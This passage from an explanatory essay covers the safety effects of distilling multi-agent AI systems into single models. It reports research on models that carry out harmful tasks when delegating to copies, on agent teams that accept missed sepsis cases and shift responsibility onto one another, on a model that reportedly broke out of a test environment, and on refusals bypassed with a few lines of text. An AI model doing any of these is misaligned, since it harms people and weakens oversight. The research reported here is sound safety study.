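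Restricting information also protects secrets, because a part that never receives a password can't reveal it. A single model that holds everything the job requires could leak any of it. In Dixit's experiments, training on harmless traces made a model leak more often, which suggests that distillation can increase this risk.

The company can restore some of the restriction with a small program that copies only the amount, the supplier's name and the account number into the student's context. The student would then miss anything useful in the rest of the email, such as a warning that the supplier's old account had been compromised.

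Hiding context can also make a system less safe. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of complete harmful tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when the tasks were split into harmless-looking pieces and sent to separate sessions. A student that sees the whole task may therefore recognise some dangers that no part of the decomposed system could.

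### Messages that people can read

In the original assistant, the worker has to send its proposal to the checker, and the checker has to return a verdict. A person can read both messages later and know that the verdict mattered, because the harness would have stopped the payment if the checker had rejected the proposal.

A student trained only on final answers writes no such messages. A student trained on traces may write "the account numbers match" before it pays, but no code makes the payment depend on that line. An evaluator can test the connection by changing the line to "the account numbers differ" partway through a run. If the student pays anyway, a reviewer can learn very little from the line about why the student paid.

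In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things a reviewer might see: the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning, a processed summary of that reasoning, and an explanation written for users. Each step away from the internal activity can lose or distort information. A summary might leave out the hesitation and backtracking that would have shown a reviewer where the model was unsure.

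Access to the raw reasoning isn't enough either. In one test, a jury of three models graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, yet it gave the right grade only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across analyses from three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human reviewers agreed moderately well on the same material, so the analyses could be judged.

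This makes losing the old messages more serious, because they were unusually easy to check. A reviewer can verify a verdict on two account numbers in seconds, but may be unable to check a page of fluent reasoning even with the full text. The harness can still log every tool call the student makes, and the student can't change that log unless someone gives it access. A reviewer can therefore see whether the student opened the supplier's record, but not what it concluded from it.

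### When the structure makes a system less safe

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of Claude models were less safe than a single agent, unlike the decomposed systems discussed so far, which were the safer option. In the main experiment, one manager split a programming job among eight coders, and the researchers compared the result with the work of a single agent built on the same model.

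The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The program couldn't meet both, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the program chose perfectly, treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would average $1,445 per patient.

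The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

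Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent does its own piece and leaves the overall outcome to others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models, but the difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for those three behaviours. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model labelled the behaviours after being given each run's outcome. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

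Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files.

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 openly harmful tasks. Each model first worked alone, then as a pair of copies in which one could delegate work to the other. In a third condition, the second copy also had simulated tools.

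| Model | Alone: complied fully | Pair: carried out the instruction fully | Pair with tools: made a malicious tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the delegating model in the paired conditions was also under pressure to finish the task. Delegation seems to have made DeepSeek much more dangerous and Claude safer, but pressure accounts for about two thirds of DeepSeek's 47-point rise. Without it, DeepSeek's rate fell from 77.6% to 46.9%, while GPT-5's rose slightly, to 40.8%.

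The middle column also includes tasks in which the second copy carried out an instruction after the first copy had removed the harmful part. GPT-5's first copy sent clearly harmful instructions to the second copy in only 2% of tasks, so some of its 36.7% may have been harmless work. The malicious tool calls are better evidence of harm, but the experiment has no single agent with tools to compare them with.

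A warning that the delegating model would be held responsible for its subordinate's actions cut DeepSeek's rate to 22.5% but raised GPT-5's to 53.1%. As with the sepsis teams, a remedy has to be tested on the model that will use it.

### Would a student copy the diffusion of responsibility?

None of these experiments trained a student on a team's work, so any answer is a prediction. A student trained on final results would probably learn the team's choices, including the choice to accept missed sepsis cases to save money. A student trained on traces might learn to write that a problem is outside its assigned task, even though no other part of the system is left to handle it.

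Distillation could also remove the cause of the problem, because the student does the whole job and the same models took more responsibility when they worked alone. This would only work if the training data don't teach the habit directly.

A lower retention ratio is better here because Mythos Preview's team scored 59 points below the single agent. If a student trained on the team's work scored 10 points below the single agent, its ratio would be −10 / −59 ≈ 0.17, meaning it had inherited about 17% of the team's deficit. A company should therefore find out whether its system is safer than the base model before trying to preserve the system's behaviour.

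Srinivasan and colleagues' teams would be useful for an experiment. A developer could train one student on the ordinary team's traces and another on traces from the team with a safety lead and a specification, then give both students a new job to do alone. If the first student tests its finished program less often than the second, it has learned to leave safety to teammates even when it has none.

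### Filters around a commercial service

Companies that sell access to a model often add other safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and systems that detect suspicious accounts. If a customer trains a student on the model's answers, the student won't have these safeguards, because they run on the seller's computers. It may still learn to refuse some requests if the answers include refusals.

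Distillation has become a political issue. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that models built this way were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, but presented no tests of the resulting models. The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models (Defense One, 2026).

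In an April memo, the White House made the stronger claim that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Removing a safeguard on purpose is different from losing a filter because it was never in the data, and a developer could do either without the other. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation and alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

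Independent tests of Moonshot's models have mostly not measured honesty or caution. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model's abilities but not what it refuses to do. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment, but American companies' models had done the same, so the incident doesn't point to distillation as the cause.

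The most relevant test is of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that it complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple method to bypass its refusals. The model has learned safeguards, but they are easy to defeat, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can leave out any filters its developer would have added.

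The test doesn't show where those refusals came from, or whether distillation weakened them. Moonshot may have trained them in separately. Finding out would require the same four arms as the invoice test: the commercial model with its filters, the student's base model, the student after training on the collected answers, and the trained student with comparable filters. Also testing the commercial model without its filters would show how much of its safety is in the weights.
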